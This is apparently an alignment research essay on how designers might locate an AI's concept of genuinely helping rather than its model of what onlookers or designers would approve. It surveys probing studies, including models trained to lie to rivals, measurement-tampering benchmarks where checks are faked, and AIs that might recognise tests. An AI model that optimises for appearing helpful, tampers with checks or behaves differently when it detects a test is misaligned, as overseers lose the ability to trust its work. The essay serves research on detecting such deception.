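The prospects are worse if natural abstractions fail altogether. In 2024, while comparing his views with Yudkowsky's, Wentworth and several readers discussed an AI that predicts the world using quantum field theory and doesn't need concepts such as "tree" or "company". One participant argued that it could still work out what people mean by "company", since it could predict how a person would answer if asked whether something was a company. Wentworth replied that the AI would understand its goal in its own terms, so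 it might do very well by its own idea of the company and of what people accept, even if people would think it had done badly.

Another participant thought the approach might work while there was a real person to predict. With nobody present, the question "would a person accept this?" would have to refer to something inside the AI, which might be quite strange. An AI trained to match a philosopher's judgments might have learned to predict sound waves in one part of his room, or the contents of a particular computer's memory. Once he left, those predictions would have nothing to do with moral philosophy. Another reply was that an AI trained on text would be constantly trained to read people's opinions out of its model of quantum fields, because it would need to do this to predict the next word of a philosopher's book.

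That reply is reassuring about whether the AI would understand people, but it makes a search less promising. Such an AI would be well practised at predicting what people say, but it might have no simple place that represents whether anyone is being helped. In Wentworth's remaining 30%, then, a search that found anything usable would probably find a judgment variable, although he thinks networks might hold values in a simple place even if natural abstractions turn out to be the wrong way to think about it.

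### Scenes chosen without human verdicts

Designers could avoid relying on labellers by using records of what happened to sort the clips. For example, a breakdown service might log whether each car reached its destination. Dropping the labels isn't enough, because whoever picks the clips is still judging which ones show helping.

If the log followed the facts about helping, apart from 10% random errors, the earlier result would reverse. The helping variable would match 90% of the entries and judgment would match 86.8%, so the evidence would favour helping by 101 bits.

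No log directly records helping. This one records that the car arrived, which also happens when a thief repairs it and drives it home, so the search would probably find a concept of working cars. The designers could combine many kinds of logs, covering tyres, meals and medicine, so that the most obvious thing the good outcomes have in common is that somebody was better off. They would still have to judge which records to include, but a mistake in that choice is less likely to match onlookers' mistakes clip by clip.

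### Searching before the AI understands its labellers

The timing of the search may matter more than any of this. The search favours the judgment variable on the thousand clips because the AI already has that variable and using it takes few bits. If the AI had no such variable, a classifier would have to build its own model of the labellers. Even a crude model that took 1,000 bits to describe would use far more bits than the 101 it gained. With a model of that size, the search would favour the helping variable until there were about 400 differing clips, or 10,000 clips in total.

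Byrnes's timetable makes this difficult, because an AI already trained on a lot of human language will have had plenty of practice predicting what people say. An earlier search would have to use scenes instead of words, perhaps with an AI that had watched only silent videos. Such an AI might learn what happens to stranded drivers before it learned what people say about it.

An early concept of helping may also be inaccurate. It could amount to little more than one person kneeling near another person's car. It would also keep changing after the designers attached reward to it. As the AI began to understand people, the concept might become more accurate or drift towards what onlookers approve of. Silent videos also contain smiles, nods and frowns, so the AI could start to model people's judgments before it learned any words.

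Designers could at least check whether the AI had started to model the labellers. They would train a small probe to predict the labels from the AI's internal activity, then test it on new clips that people had labelled wrongly. If the probe predicted the labellers' mistakes as well as their correct answers, the AI would already contain the information needed to model them, and it would be too late for an early search.

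## Can cases where people judge wrongly tell the two apart?

Designers could deliberately produce clips that people label wrongly and use them as a test, because only these clips separate the helping variable from the judgment variable. This is a more direct use of the clips than timing a search. A *divergence case* is a case in which a person's judgment of the facts differs from the facts themselves.

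Psychologists faced the same problem with apes and children. In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett described it in a comment on experiments meant to show that a chimpanzee understood what people were thinking. As long as a man is right about where his food is, an animal that expects him to look where he believes it is will behave just like one that expects him to look where it really is. Their behavior can differ only when his belief is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built an experiment on this idea in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it to another cupboard while he is out. A child who says that Maxi will look in the first cupboard is keeping track of his belief, while one who names the second is answering from the facts.

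Children pass this test by recognizing where Maxi thinks the chocolate is, but the designers would hope for a concept that tracks where it actually is.

### Four kinds of scene

An act can help or harm, and it can look like either, which gives four kinds of scene.

| Scene | Example | Helping variable | Judgment variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps and looks it | A stranger fits a sound spare tyre | Active | Active |
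| Helps but looks harmful | A passer-by smashes a car window and drags the driver out, because fuel is leaking where onlookers can't see it | Active | Inactive |
| Harms but looks helpful | A stranger fits a spare that he has secretly damaged | Inactive | Active |
| Harms and looks it | A man takes a wheel and drives off with it | Inactive | Inactive |

As before, the AI has to know more than the onlookers in the two misleading scenes. A candidate concept behaves like the helping variable if it is active for the smashed window and inactive for the damaged spare, and like the judgment variable if the reverse is true. A mixture of the two would be partly active for both scenes.

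The same scenes can also improve the search. Suppose the designers make 250 of each kind and sort all 1,000 by what really happened.

| Variable | Average over the 500 that help | Average over the 500 that harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping | 500/500 = 1.00 | 0/500 = 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Judgment | 250/500 = 0.50 | 250/500 = 0.50 | 0.00 |

Subtracting the averages now gives d = 1.00h + 0.00j, whereas the earlier clips gave a mixture of h and j. If the designers instead sorted the same scenes by what onlookers would say, they would get j alone, so one set of scenes can locate both variables.

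Correct labels would not have been enough. Suppose the designers had kept the earlier thousand clips and corrected all 40 wrong labels. Of the 500 clips that showed real help, 480 would still look like help, and so would 20 of the other 500. The subtraction would give

d = 1.00h + (0.96 − 0.04)j = 1.00h + 0.92j

The share of judgment that remains is the fraction of helpful scenes that look helpful minus the fraction of harmful scenes that do. It disappears only when the two fractions are equal, which almost never happens in ordinary footage. (A classifier trained on the corrected labels could manage without the balance, because it can put all its weight on helping.)

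Other differences between the scenes can still affect d. If every scene that harms but looks helpful involves a liar, and no other scene does, then deceit is present in half the harmful scenes and in none of the helpful ones. The subtraction would then leave −0.50 times the activity for deceit in d. To avoid this, the designers would need some scenes in which the stranger hadn't noticed the crack in the spare, and some in which helpers lie about what they are doing.

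The designers may also misjudge some scenes. If they misjudged 10% of the misleading scenes of each kind, they would label 25 harmful acts as helpful and 25 helpful acts as harmful. The result would be d = 0.90h + 0.10j, which is still much better than before. A plan that helps but looks bad would score 0.90, and a plan that only looks helpful would score 0.10.

### A model that lies to its rivals

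A recent experiment shows how badly a search can go wrong without divergence cases. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) gave language models a secret bit, 0 or 1, in the prompt. A user who claimed to be an ally or a rival then asked for the bit. Training rewarded the models for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite.

Jayabahu then trained probes to read the bit from the models' internal activity. On the ally trials, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give always match, so a probe trained only on those trials could have learned to detect either one. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

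Jayabahu compared probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen case with a true bit of 1 scores higher than a randomly chosen case with a true bit of 0. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. One model, Gemma-2-9B, lied to rivals on every trial tested. On the rival trials, the ally-trained probe scored 0.006 at the model's final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activity. Someone who took the ally-trained probe for a truth probe might have wrongly concluded that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

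A probe trained only on agreeing cases doesn't always fail on disagreeing ones, and its accuracy on agreeing cases doesn't show whether it will. In two models that had learned to give every rival the same answer, the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, Jayabahu took two probes that had been perfect on new ally trials and applied them to the same rival trials of Llama-3.1-8B. One scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

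The mixed training also supplied about twice as many examples, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra data. Because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may be detecting a stored copy of it. When the models had to infer the bit, none lied reliably enough to test. Also, the rival variable here is the answer the task prescribes, which is simpler than a prediction of someone else's opinion.

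### Searching for truth without labels

Earlier researchers tried to avoid human judgment by using no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

They take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and give the model two versions of it, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No". They record the activity for each version and subtract the average for all "Yes" or all "No" texts, so that the last word itself matters less. Then they train a probe to turn the activity into a probability that the text is true, by minimising

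L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when the probe is confident. If a probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. A probe that always gives 0.5 to both has a loss of 0.25, all from the second term.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Excluding one model that had trained on most of the sets, probes trained without labels were right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after a correction for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, they began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. One model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

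That test separates what a model has worked out from what it says, but it doesn't separate either from what people believe. Collin Burns acknowledged this. He guessed that the language models of the time might represent only what a human would say is true, and that a far more capable model would also represent what it believes itself. A search for consistency might then find either the model's own beliefs or its representation of human ones, since human beliefs are fairly consistent too.

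A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this concern in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They first proved that the loss can't identify knowledge, because any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reduce it to zero. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question contains the letter q, and swap them when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero. Which feature a search finds in practice therefore depends on which is most prominent in the activity.

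The experiments support this. Farquhar and colleagues used prompts that asked whether a film review was positive or negative and ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the probes learned to detect which word was present, and accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Another version was closer to the judgment variable. Its prompts described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers, which the probes learned.

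In the most realistic version, Alice never states a view of the text in question. Earlier examples show only that she gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes, which differed only in their random starting numbers, predicted Alice's wrong answers. Two other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct answers.

Farquhar and colleagues admit they don't know whether the probes tracked Alice's beliefs. When her opinion was in the prompt, a probe could have succeeded by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. That explanation fits the company experiment less well, since Alice hadn't yet given an opinion there.

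Burns and his critics disagree mainly about how many truth-like features a model keeps track of. He expected only a few on a typical question. If researchers could list them all, they would need perhaps one to three more bits of information to pick the right one from two to eight candidates. Farquhar and colleagues expect many more, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Their experiments don't settle the number, since they put Alice in the prompt themselves. But a single rival feature was enough to mislead the search, and an AI that watches people all day will have at least one.

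Unsupervised methods have improved since then. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes a method that uses no human labels but performs about as well as training on them in tasks involving common misconceptions, mathematics and judgments of helpfulness. This is a good result, but it doesn't show whether the method would give correct answers when the human labels were wrong.

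### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes so they could measure whether probes follow the facts when a model gives false answers. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a particular kind of error when it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 31 + 46 = 87. On reviews, he looks for any of 2,000 positive words. This second error resembles an onlooker's, since Bob goes by how the review looks.

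Mallen and colleagues did this for 12 sets of questions and eight models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. They trained probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As in Jayabahu's game, the training cases did not determine whether a probe would follow the correct answer or the model's answer.

Most of the probes followed the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues compare each probe's score with the scores of two reference probes. The lower score comes from a probe that has learned Bob's errors, and the higher from one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between these two scores, and still recovered 75% when the training questions were easy and Bob's were hard.

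The results depended on which part of the model the probes read. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Probes on the middle layers generally matched the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the output instead. Jayabahu later saw the same pattern, as ally-trained probes that failed at the final layer had worked well at earlier ones. Designers looking for a helping variable should therefore collect candidates from several layers and run the four scenes on each, because a candidate taken from just before the AI says "that's helping" is the most likely to be tied to what it says.

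The unsupervised methods did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% when they trained it on everyone's questions. This supports Farquhar and colleagues, because Bob's answers add another regular pattern that a search can find.

The encouraging results apply only partly to helping. Training made the model itself answer as Bob, rather than predict Bob's opinion while holding its own view. The experiment shows that a model can represent the correct answer while giving a wrong one, and that a simple probe trained on cases where the two agree can often find it. That makes the helping variable look easier to find than Jayabahu's results do. But nobody had used training labels that followed Bob's errors, the way labels based on ordinary onlookers' judgment would follow the onlookers'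 errors.

### Programs that fake a diamond

The experiment closest to the SmartVault, the ELK report's imaginary building with a diamond inside, comes from *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). It uses short computer programs in which a protector and a robber each act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Afterwards, three checks measure how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond is gone but all three checks pass, because somebody has left a rock of the same hardness and rewritten the code for the other two checks.

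A model first learns to predict the results of the checks. Researchers then have to turn it into a detector that distinguishes a real diamond from a faked one. They have a trusted set of simple programs, in which the checks are always right, and a larger untrusted set, in which the checks are sometimes wrong and the errors aren't labeled. Three other tasks have the same form, including one that uses stories about an AI that must earn a profit and may deceive its auditor, and one that uses functions that may pass their tests while being wrong.

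On the stories, probes trained only on the trusted examples ranked the fakes above the real successes more than half the time.

Roger and colleagues also tried a version of removing the rival concept first. They found the direction that separates examples passing every check from the rest, deleted it, and used the trusted examples to train a probe on what was left. This beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs and the stories but not on the functions, although the models were poor at predicting the tests there. No method matched a probe trained on the true answers.

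One of their better methods uses examples where the checks disagree. If one check passes and another fails, researchers can tell that something has gone wrong without knowing where the diamond is. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise these cases, then used it to look for tampering in cases where all the checks passed. It was the best method on the stories, though still far from perfect.

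For helping, the equivalent would be scenes that onlookers disagree about, since they can't all be right. A designer could collect these scenes without knowing who was right. However, the method needs some attempts at deception to fool only some onlookers. If every bad spare fooled everyone, there would be few disagreements to learn from.

### Truth, plausibility or common opinion

Later studies of truth probes have often had mixed results. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested 16 models and found that common methods didn't produce a direction for truth that was both reliable and carried over to new material. Some methods did worse than asking the model. They also found a signal for "neither true nor false" that was separate from the signals for true and false. An AI may likewise have separate activity for scenes where it can't tell whether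 anybody was helped, and a search that sorts every scene into two groups would mix this activity in.

A truth probe that works might still be tracking opinion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) acknowledges that language models learn mostly by imitating human text, so truth probes probably capture an overlap between what is widely believed and what is objectively true.

Telling the two apart requires statements that are false but that somebody believes. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) took such statements from history in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had models play characters such as Charles Darwin and tested four main kinds of statement, which match the four scenes. Each statement was true or false by today's knowledge, and the character would have either accepted or rejected it. For example, Darwin would have accepted the false statement that light travels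 through a substance called the luminiferous aether.

They scaled the probe so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. After they trained Llama 3.3 70B to stay in character, false statements the character believed scored 0.43, and true statements he also believed scored 0.86. The training had raised the score of the false statements by only 0.05. So the probe wasn't simply following the character's beliefs, even though the model asserted them fluently.

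But if the rise was only 0.05 and both figures use the same scale, those falsehoods must have scored about 0.38 before the training, well above the average for falsehoods. This may be because the probe partly tracks how plausible a statement sounds or how often people have written it. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probes may be tracking coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

They also found that a different kind of training, which leaves a model broadly misaligned, raised the scores of false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28. Training could similarly change a concept that had already passed a test.

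Nearly every statement that counts as true in these experiments is also one that informed people now accept, so a probe for modern educated opinion would do just as well as a probe for truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) has the same gap by design. It examines whether probes can recover a model's default answer while the model plays a character with contrary views, and it drops every question on which the default answer differs from the accepted one. This is sensible for catching lies about facts the model has certainly learned, but it removes the questions that could separate the model's view from the accepted one.

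Researchers can create such questions by teaching a model something false. *Believe It or Not* (2025) does this by prompting and by further training, and then applies truth probes. The probes mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true when the statements came as multiple-choice questions. The results for conversations were less clear because the unaltered model also scored high there, which suggests that the probe itself worked poorly. The multiple-choice result is some evidence that probes follow what the model has learned rather than what is true, which is what designers should want from an AI's own concept. But a model that has read that something is true will probably also expect people to say it is, and this experiment doesn't separate the model's own concept of truth from its model of human judgment.

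### When the designers are wrong too

All these experiments require someone to know the right answers. Mallen and colleagues say it isn't practical to run them in areas where human experts struggle, because there would be no known answers to check the probe against. Roger and colleagues know where the diamond is because they wrote the programs. In real use, the untrusted cases are the ones people don't understand, so nobody can supply the true answers for even a few of them.

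The four scenes have the same weakness. They fool the onlookers but not the designers, so a variable that tracks the designers' own verdict passes the test perfectly. Call the activity for that variable e. If it is as strong as the others, and the designers sort all 1,000 scenes correctly, then subtraction gives

d = 1.00h + 0.00j + 1.00e

The search has ruled out the AI's model of how ordinary onlookers judge, but not its model of how the designers running the search judge. To tell that second model from the AI's own concept, the designers would need a scene that fools them too.

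| Scene | Someone is helped | Onlookers' verdict | Designers' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound spare | Yes | Helping | Helping |
| Spare that the designers know is damaged | No | Helping | Not helping |
| Spare with a flaw that the designers missed | No | Helping | Helping |

The designers would label the last scene as helping. If the AI had noticed the flaw, its helping variable would be inactive. The designers would count that as a mistake, so the only scene that could reveal the wrong concept would count as evidence against the right one.

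How much this matters depends on how good the designers' judgment is and on how hard the AI searches for plans. An AI that valued the verdict of well-informed designers would be much safer than one that valued the verdict of a daughter on a video call. But if it found acts that fooled the designers, none of their tests would have covered those acts.

A variable for the designers' verdict may also behave oddly outside the test. In the test, the designers know the spare is damaged because they damaged it. On a real road, nobody has set up the scene, so it is unclear whose knowledge the AI would use to work out the verdict.

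### Waiting for the facts

Some things that nobody can judge today become obvious later. Designers could record the concept's activity now and compare it with what they learn in a year, when, for example, the damaged spare may have burst. This would let them use cases that fooled even experts at the time.

Hindsight can rule out a variable for what people say today, but not one for what they will eventually say. The second may even fit the labels better than a variable for helping. Suppose 40 of 1,000 past cases involved a hidden harm, and 20 of these came to light within the year. The designers can use those 20 as divergence cases, but they still label the other 20 as helping. A variable for people's verdict after a year would match all 1,000 labels, while the helping variable would match 980. If 10% of the labels were also wrong at random, the 20 mislabeled cases would provide about 51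 bits of evidence for the verdict variable in a search for the best fit.

Designers could reduce the problem by choosing scenes that the AI expects to stay secret, such as one in which a mechanic fits a damaged spare to a car that is crushed for scrap the same night. The designers know what happened, so they can still score the result. But the AI must not realise that they know, and this will be harder to arrange as AIs get better at recognising tests.

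### Better judges and harder questions

Designers can also use judges with different amounts of knowledge. In a method called *sandwiching*, which Mallen and colleagues relate to their own, researchers give a technique only non-experts' labels and then check the results against experts' judgments. For the old man recovering from a stroke, the designers could use his daughter's labels to find the concept of helping, then test it on cases where a nurse disagreed with her. If the concept matched the nurse's judgment every time, it wouldn't be tracking the daughter's opinion.

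The judges can improve further by using AI assistants or by watching two AIs debate each case, but the concept could still be the AI's model of the best judge's verdict. Better judges may be enough for tyres, but they are less reassuring for an AI that plans medical research, where even the best judges miss a great deal.

Another approach is to test a concept on easy cases and hope that it still works on hard ones. Mallen and colleagues' 75% is the most encouraging result for this approach. But their hard questions involve larger numbers, less populous cities or passages that are difficult for a language model, and people know the answers to all of them. The experiment measures whether a probe keeps working as questions get harder for the model, and a probe for an expert's opinion could also pass that test.

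Later evidence is less favourable even on those terms. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that truth probes generalise significantly worse once a task takes even a few more steps. Deciding whether an act helps often takes several steps, such as working out that a cracked tyre will fail at speed and that the driver is heading for the motorway. A concept that passes on scenes where the harm is immediate could therefore stop working on scenes where the harm has to be worked out in steps.

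Burns suggested a test for which the designers don't need to know the right answers, only that people can't tell what they are. On questions too hard for any human, a variable for what people would say should be about halfway between yes and no, since people would say they didn't know, while a variable for what the AI believes should be close to yes or no. To test a concept of helping, the designers could show the AI scenes that leave every onlooker undecided but give the AI enough evidence to be sure.

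Confidence alone proves little, because a probe for an irrelevant distinction, such as bananas versus sheds, would also give confident answers. So the designers would use this test only on candidates that had already passed the tests on the four kinds of scene. It would then rule out the designers' own verdict in every case where they were aware that they didn't know the answer. It wouldn't help where they were sure but wrong, and it wouldn't rule out the imagined verdict of somebody who knew everything the AI knows. To distinguish that verdict from helping, the designers would have to alter the AI's internal states and see what changes.

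## Can the concept's causes and effects inside the model tell them apart?

Tests on known scenes compare a candidate concept with answers that somebody already has. Designers can learn more by making an *intervention*, a change to one feature of a scene or one state inside the AI, and watching what else changes. An intervention can separate the helping variable from the judgment variable only if the AI has both. Experiments on human brains and on language models give some reason to expect that it would have both.

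### Neurons that follow another person's belief

Jamali, Grannan and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others’ beliefs in humans*, recorded single neurons in a ridge along the top of the frontal lobe in patients who were awake during surgery. The patients were having a brain stimulator implanted, mostly for tremor or Parkinson's disease. They listened to short stories and answered a question about each. In one story, the patient and Tom see a jar on a table, Tom leaves, and the patient moves the jar to a cupboard. The question is where Tom thinks the jar is. In a matching story without Tom, the patient photographs the jar before moving it, and the question is where the jar is in the picture.

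Of 212 neurons in 11 patients, 49 had activity that predicted whether the other person's belief was true or false. About 5 would have done so by chance at the threshold the researchers used. Together, the activity of the 49 predicted this correctly 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A decoder trained on these neurons' responses to beliefs was right only 50% of the time on the stories about physical things, so the neurons weren't just responding to something having moved.

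In another version, Tom leaves the room but watches through the window as the jar moves. The jar ends up in the same place as in the earlier version, and only what Tom sees has changed. The neurons still predicted with 77% accuracy whether his belief was true.

Jamali and colleagues also recorded 112 neurons in four more patients, who sometimes had to judge whether a belief of their own was true or false. Thirty neurons tracked another person's belief and 31 tracked the patient's own. Ten did both, close to the 8 or so expected if the two abilities were unrelated (30 × 31 / 112). The two signals therefore seem to run independently through the same tissue rather than through separate cells reserved for each, and designers should expect each variable to appear in an AI as a direction in its activity rather than as a single neuron.

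These neurons are in the cortex, which in Byrnes's account functions roughly as the world model. An AI with a similar design could plausibly learn a signal for an onlooker's view that is distinct from its own view.

The comparison is loose, though. The patients had to imagine their own false beliefs, since nobody can believe something they know is false. So the experiment didn't compare Tom's view with what the patients actually knew about where the jar was. Also, a neuron that distinguishes true beliefs from false ones tracks whether belief and fact match. A variable in an AI that did the same would separate the two misleading scenes in the earlier test from the two straightforward ones. Neither the helping variable nor the judgment variable does this.

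### Two views of a jug of milk

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for the same distinction in language models with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a jug with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers then add a statement about what is in the jug. The statement can be true or false, and Noor can believe it or not, which gives the same four combinations as the scenes of helping.

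They trained a separate probe on each *attention head* of a model called Mistral-7B. Attention heads move information from one word to another. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than guessing at whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time. The model held both pieces of information, and the truth was much easier to find. This is mildly good news for a search for the concept of helping, although the stories state the facts outright and real scenes don't.

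Zhu and colleagues then pushed the model's activity along the directions they had found while it answered questions about what a character believed. The table shows how often its answers were right.

| Push applied | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% |
| Random directions | 97% | 33% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% |
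| Towards "the character believes it and it is false" | 85% | 66% |

The character's belief could be read from its direction, but pushing along that direction changed almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for the truth may have overpowered the signal for the belief. Designers who judged candidates only by their effects might have rejected a real judgment variable here.

The combined direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs and raised the model's accuracy in predicting what mistaken characters would do from 30% to 40%. It lowered accuracy on true beliefs, partly because the model gave more answers that the grading program couldn't recognise. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% and lowered it on true ones from 73% to 63%. The share of stories for which the model got both versions right hardly changed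 (37% to 38%). That looks more like a shift toward one answer than better tracking of what characters believe.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that found the all-seeing view fairly stable inside models, while representations of other people's beliefs shifted with the prompt's wording, even when the wording shouldn't matter. Designers who find a judgment variable with one set of phrases may therefore have trouble recognising it with another.

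### Beliefs worked out on demand

A probe shows that information is present, but not how the model uses it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how larger models use such information, mainly in one with 70 billion parameters. In their stories, two characters each fill an opaque container with a drink, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. A character who couldn't see the other fill a container doesn't know what it holds, so the right answer is "unknown".

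In each experiment, the researchers ran the model on 80 pairs of stories. For each pair, they copied activity from one run into the same place in the other and checked the answer. In one pair, the original answer was "coffee" and the other story's answer was "tea". When they copied activity from any of layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", the other drink in the original story. They had evidently copied a pointer to a drink, something like "the one mentioned first", rather than the drink itself. When they copied activity from beyond layer 56, the model gave the other story's answer, such as "tea", in all 80 cases.

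So as it processed the story, the model kept track of who had filled which container with what, rather than storing each character's belief as a finished item. It looked up the answer when the question came. Prakash and colleagues point out that this suits a system that processes the story before it receives the question.

A clip of someone helping, shown to evoke the concept, might therefore not activate any judgment variable until something calls for a verdict. A search that used silent clips, with nobody about to speak, would then be less likely to pick up the judgment variable by mistake. But a designer trying to find and remove that variable might also miss it. The delay may not occur in a brain-like system, because an AI that constantly predicts how the people around it will react has more reason to work out their verdicts as it goes along.

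Prakash and colleagues also added a sentence saying whether one character could see the other. Copying the activity for that sentence from a "can see" story into a "can't see" story changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. This worked in layers 10 to 23 but not in layers 24 to 31. There, the model held two linked copies of the information, one at the sentence and one at the question, and the answer changed only when both copies were changed.

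All of these experiments used stories the model had answered questions about correctly. In the main set, a character who misses something is ignorant of it rather than mistaken about it. Prakash and colleagues report finding the same mechanism in the stories Zhu and colleagues used, where characters do hold false beliefs.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026) puts belief and fact very close together, as its title indicates. If one slot served for both, the same internal activity could stand for what a syringe contains or for what somebody thinks it contains, depending on what the model was working out. Designers who rewarded the slot would reward whichever of the two it held at the time. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for discovering such mechanisms, reports a cleaner division in Pythia-1B, a very small model. One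 attention head handles beliefs attributed to other people, and three others handle personal beliefs. Disabling these heads confirmed their roles.

### Models that answer the wrong question

A model can hold both a fact and somebody's belief about it and still use the wrong one. Suzgun and colleagues asked 24 language models 13,000 questions, according to Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). The newer models, released from May 2024 onwards, were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false than when it was true. They tended to correct the user instead. When the question attributed the belief to a third person, such as Mary, a false belief lowered their accuracy by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

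Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, tested whether the models lacked the ability to report a belief or were answering a different question. They gave 10 models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", to which the answer is always yes. When X was false, the models were right 48.3% of the time on average, across four ways of stating a belief. Telling them not to check the facts raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to check lowered it to 37.2%. So the models could often report the belief, but by default they tended to judge whether the claim was true.

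Models did 50 percentage points better on true claims than on false ones when the phrasing was "I vaguely remember that X", but 14 points worse when it was "I seriously doubt that X".

This is the designers' problem in reverse, because prompts about an opinion evoked the facts, or at least what the models had learned to treat as facts. The same mistake would spoil an attempt to find the judgment variable and subtract it, because a prompt such as "Would people call this helping?" might also evoke much of the helping variable.

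### A nurse behind a curtain

Suppose the AI does have both variables. A woman recovering from a hip operation has been prescribed daily injections to prevent blood clots. A nurse fills the syringe at a counter behind a curtain, then gives the injection while the woman's son watches from beside the bed. The AI sees both the counter and the bed through separate cameras. In some versions, the nurse puts the drug in her pocket and fills the syringe with salt water. In some, the curtain is open and the son can see the counter.

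| | Curtain closed | Curtain open |
|---|---|---|
| Real drug | Helping 1, judgment 1 | Helping 1, judgment 1 |
| Salt water | Helping 0, judgment 1 | Helping 0, judgment 0 |

Swapping the drug for salt water behind a closed curtain changes what happens to the woman but not what her son sees, so the helping variable should fall and the judgment variable should stay the same. Opening the curtain then lets the son see the salt water without changing what is in the syringe, so only the judgment variable should fall.

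A test on known cases would use these same scenes but compare them differently. Here, designers change one thing and measure how far the candidate moves, so the ward, the needle and the nurse's kind manner cancel out.

The test also measures a mixture. Along the direction from the thousand clips, d = 0.92h + 1.00j, the score falls by 0.92 when the designers change the facts and by 1.00 when they change the son's view. The falls would also reflect any difference in strength between the two signals, so the designers wouldn't need to know the strengths in advance.

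Two further comparisons guard against other explanations. Opening the curtain when the drug is real should change neither variable, so a candidate that rises or falls may be tracking curtains, or whether somebody is watching. If the nurse secretly swaps one bottle of the drug for an identical bottle, a candidate for helping should not change. If it falls, it may be tracking secretive behaviour.

Jamali and colleagues' story about the window covers half of this test because it changes only what Tom sees. In *Constructing Others' Beliefs from One's Own Using Medial Frontal Cortex*, Kolling, Braunsdorf and colleagues (2021) used a related contrast on healthy volunteers, varying which information each volunteer shared with others and which was private. Brain scans suggested that the medial frontal cortex has an important role in decisions that use the private information.

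Holding the son's view fixed takes some care. A nurse who has just stolen a drug may look nervous, and an AI that reads faces well may predict that the son will notice. The designers can avoid this by using the same bedside footage in both versions and changing only the footage of the counter. They also need a swap that the AI expects to stay secret. Swapping out a painkiller wouldn't work, because the son would soon see his mother in pain. A missing dose of a drug that prevents clots is harder to notice, and if a clot did form, he would probably blame bad luck.

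Holding the facts fixed can be just as hard, because a son who sees the swap will call a doctor, and his mother may then get the right drug. The designers should therefore record the candidate's activity during the injection and make clear that they are asking about this act by this nurse.

### Changing the concept directly

In the other test, the designers keep the scene the same, change the candidate's activity inside the AI, and see what the AI then predicts. This is one way to follow up on the ELK report's suggestion that a neuron's relationships to other neurons might reveal what it represents.

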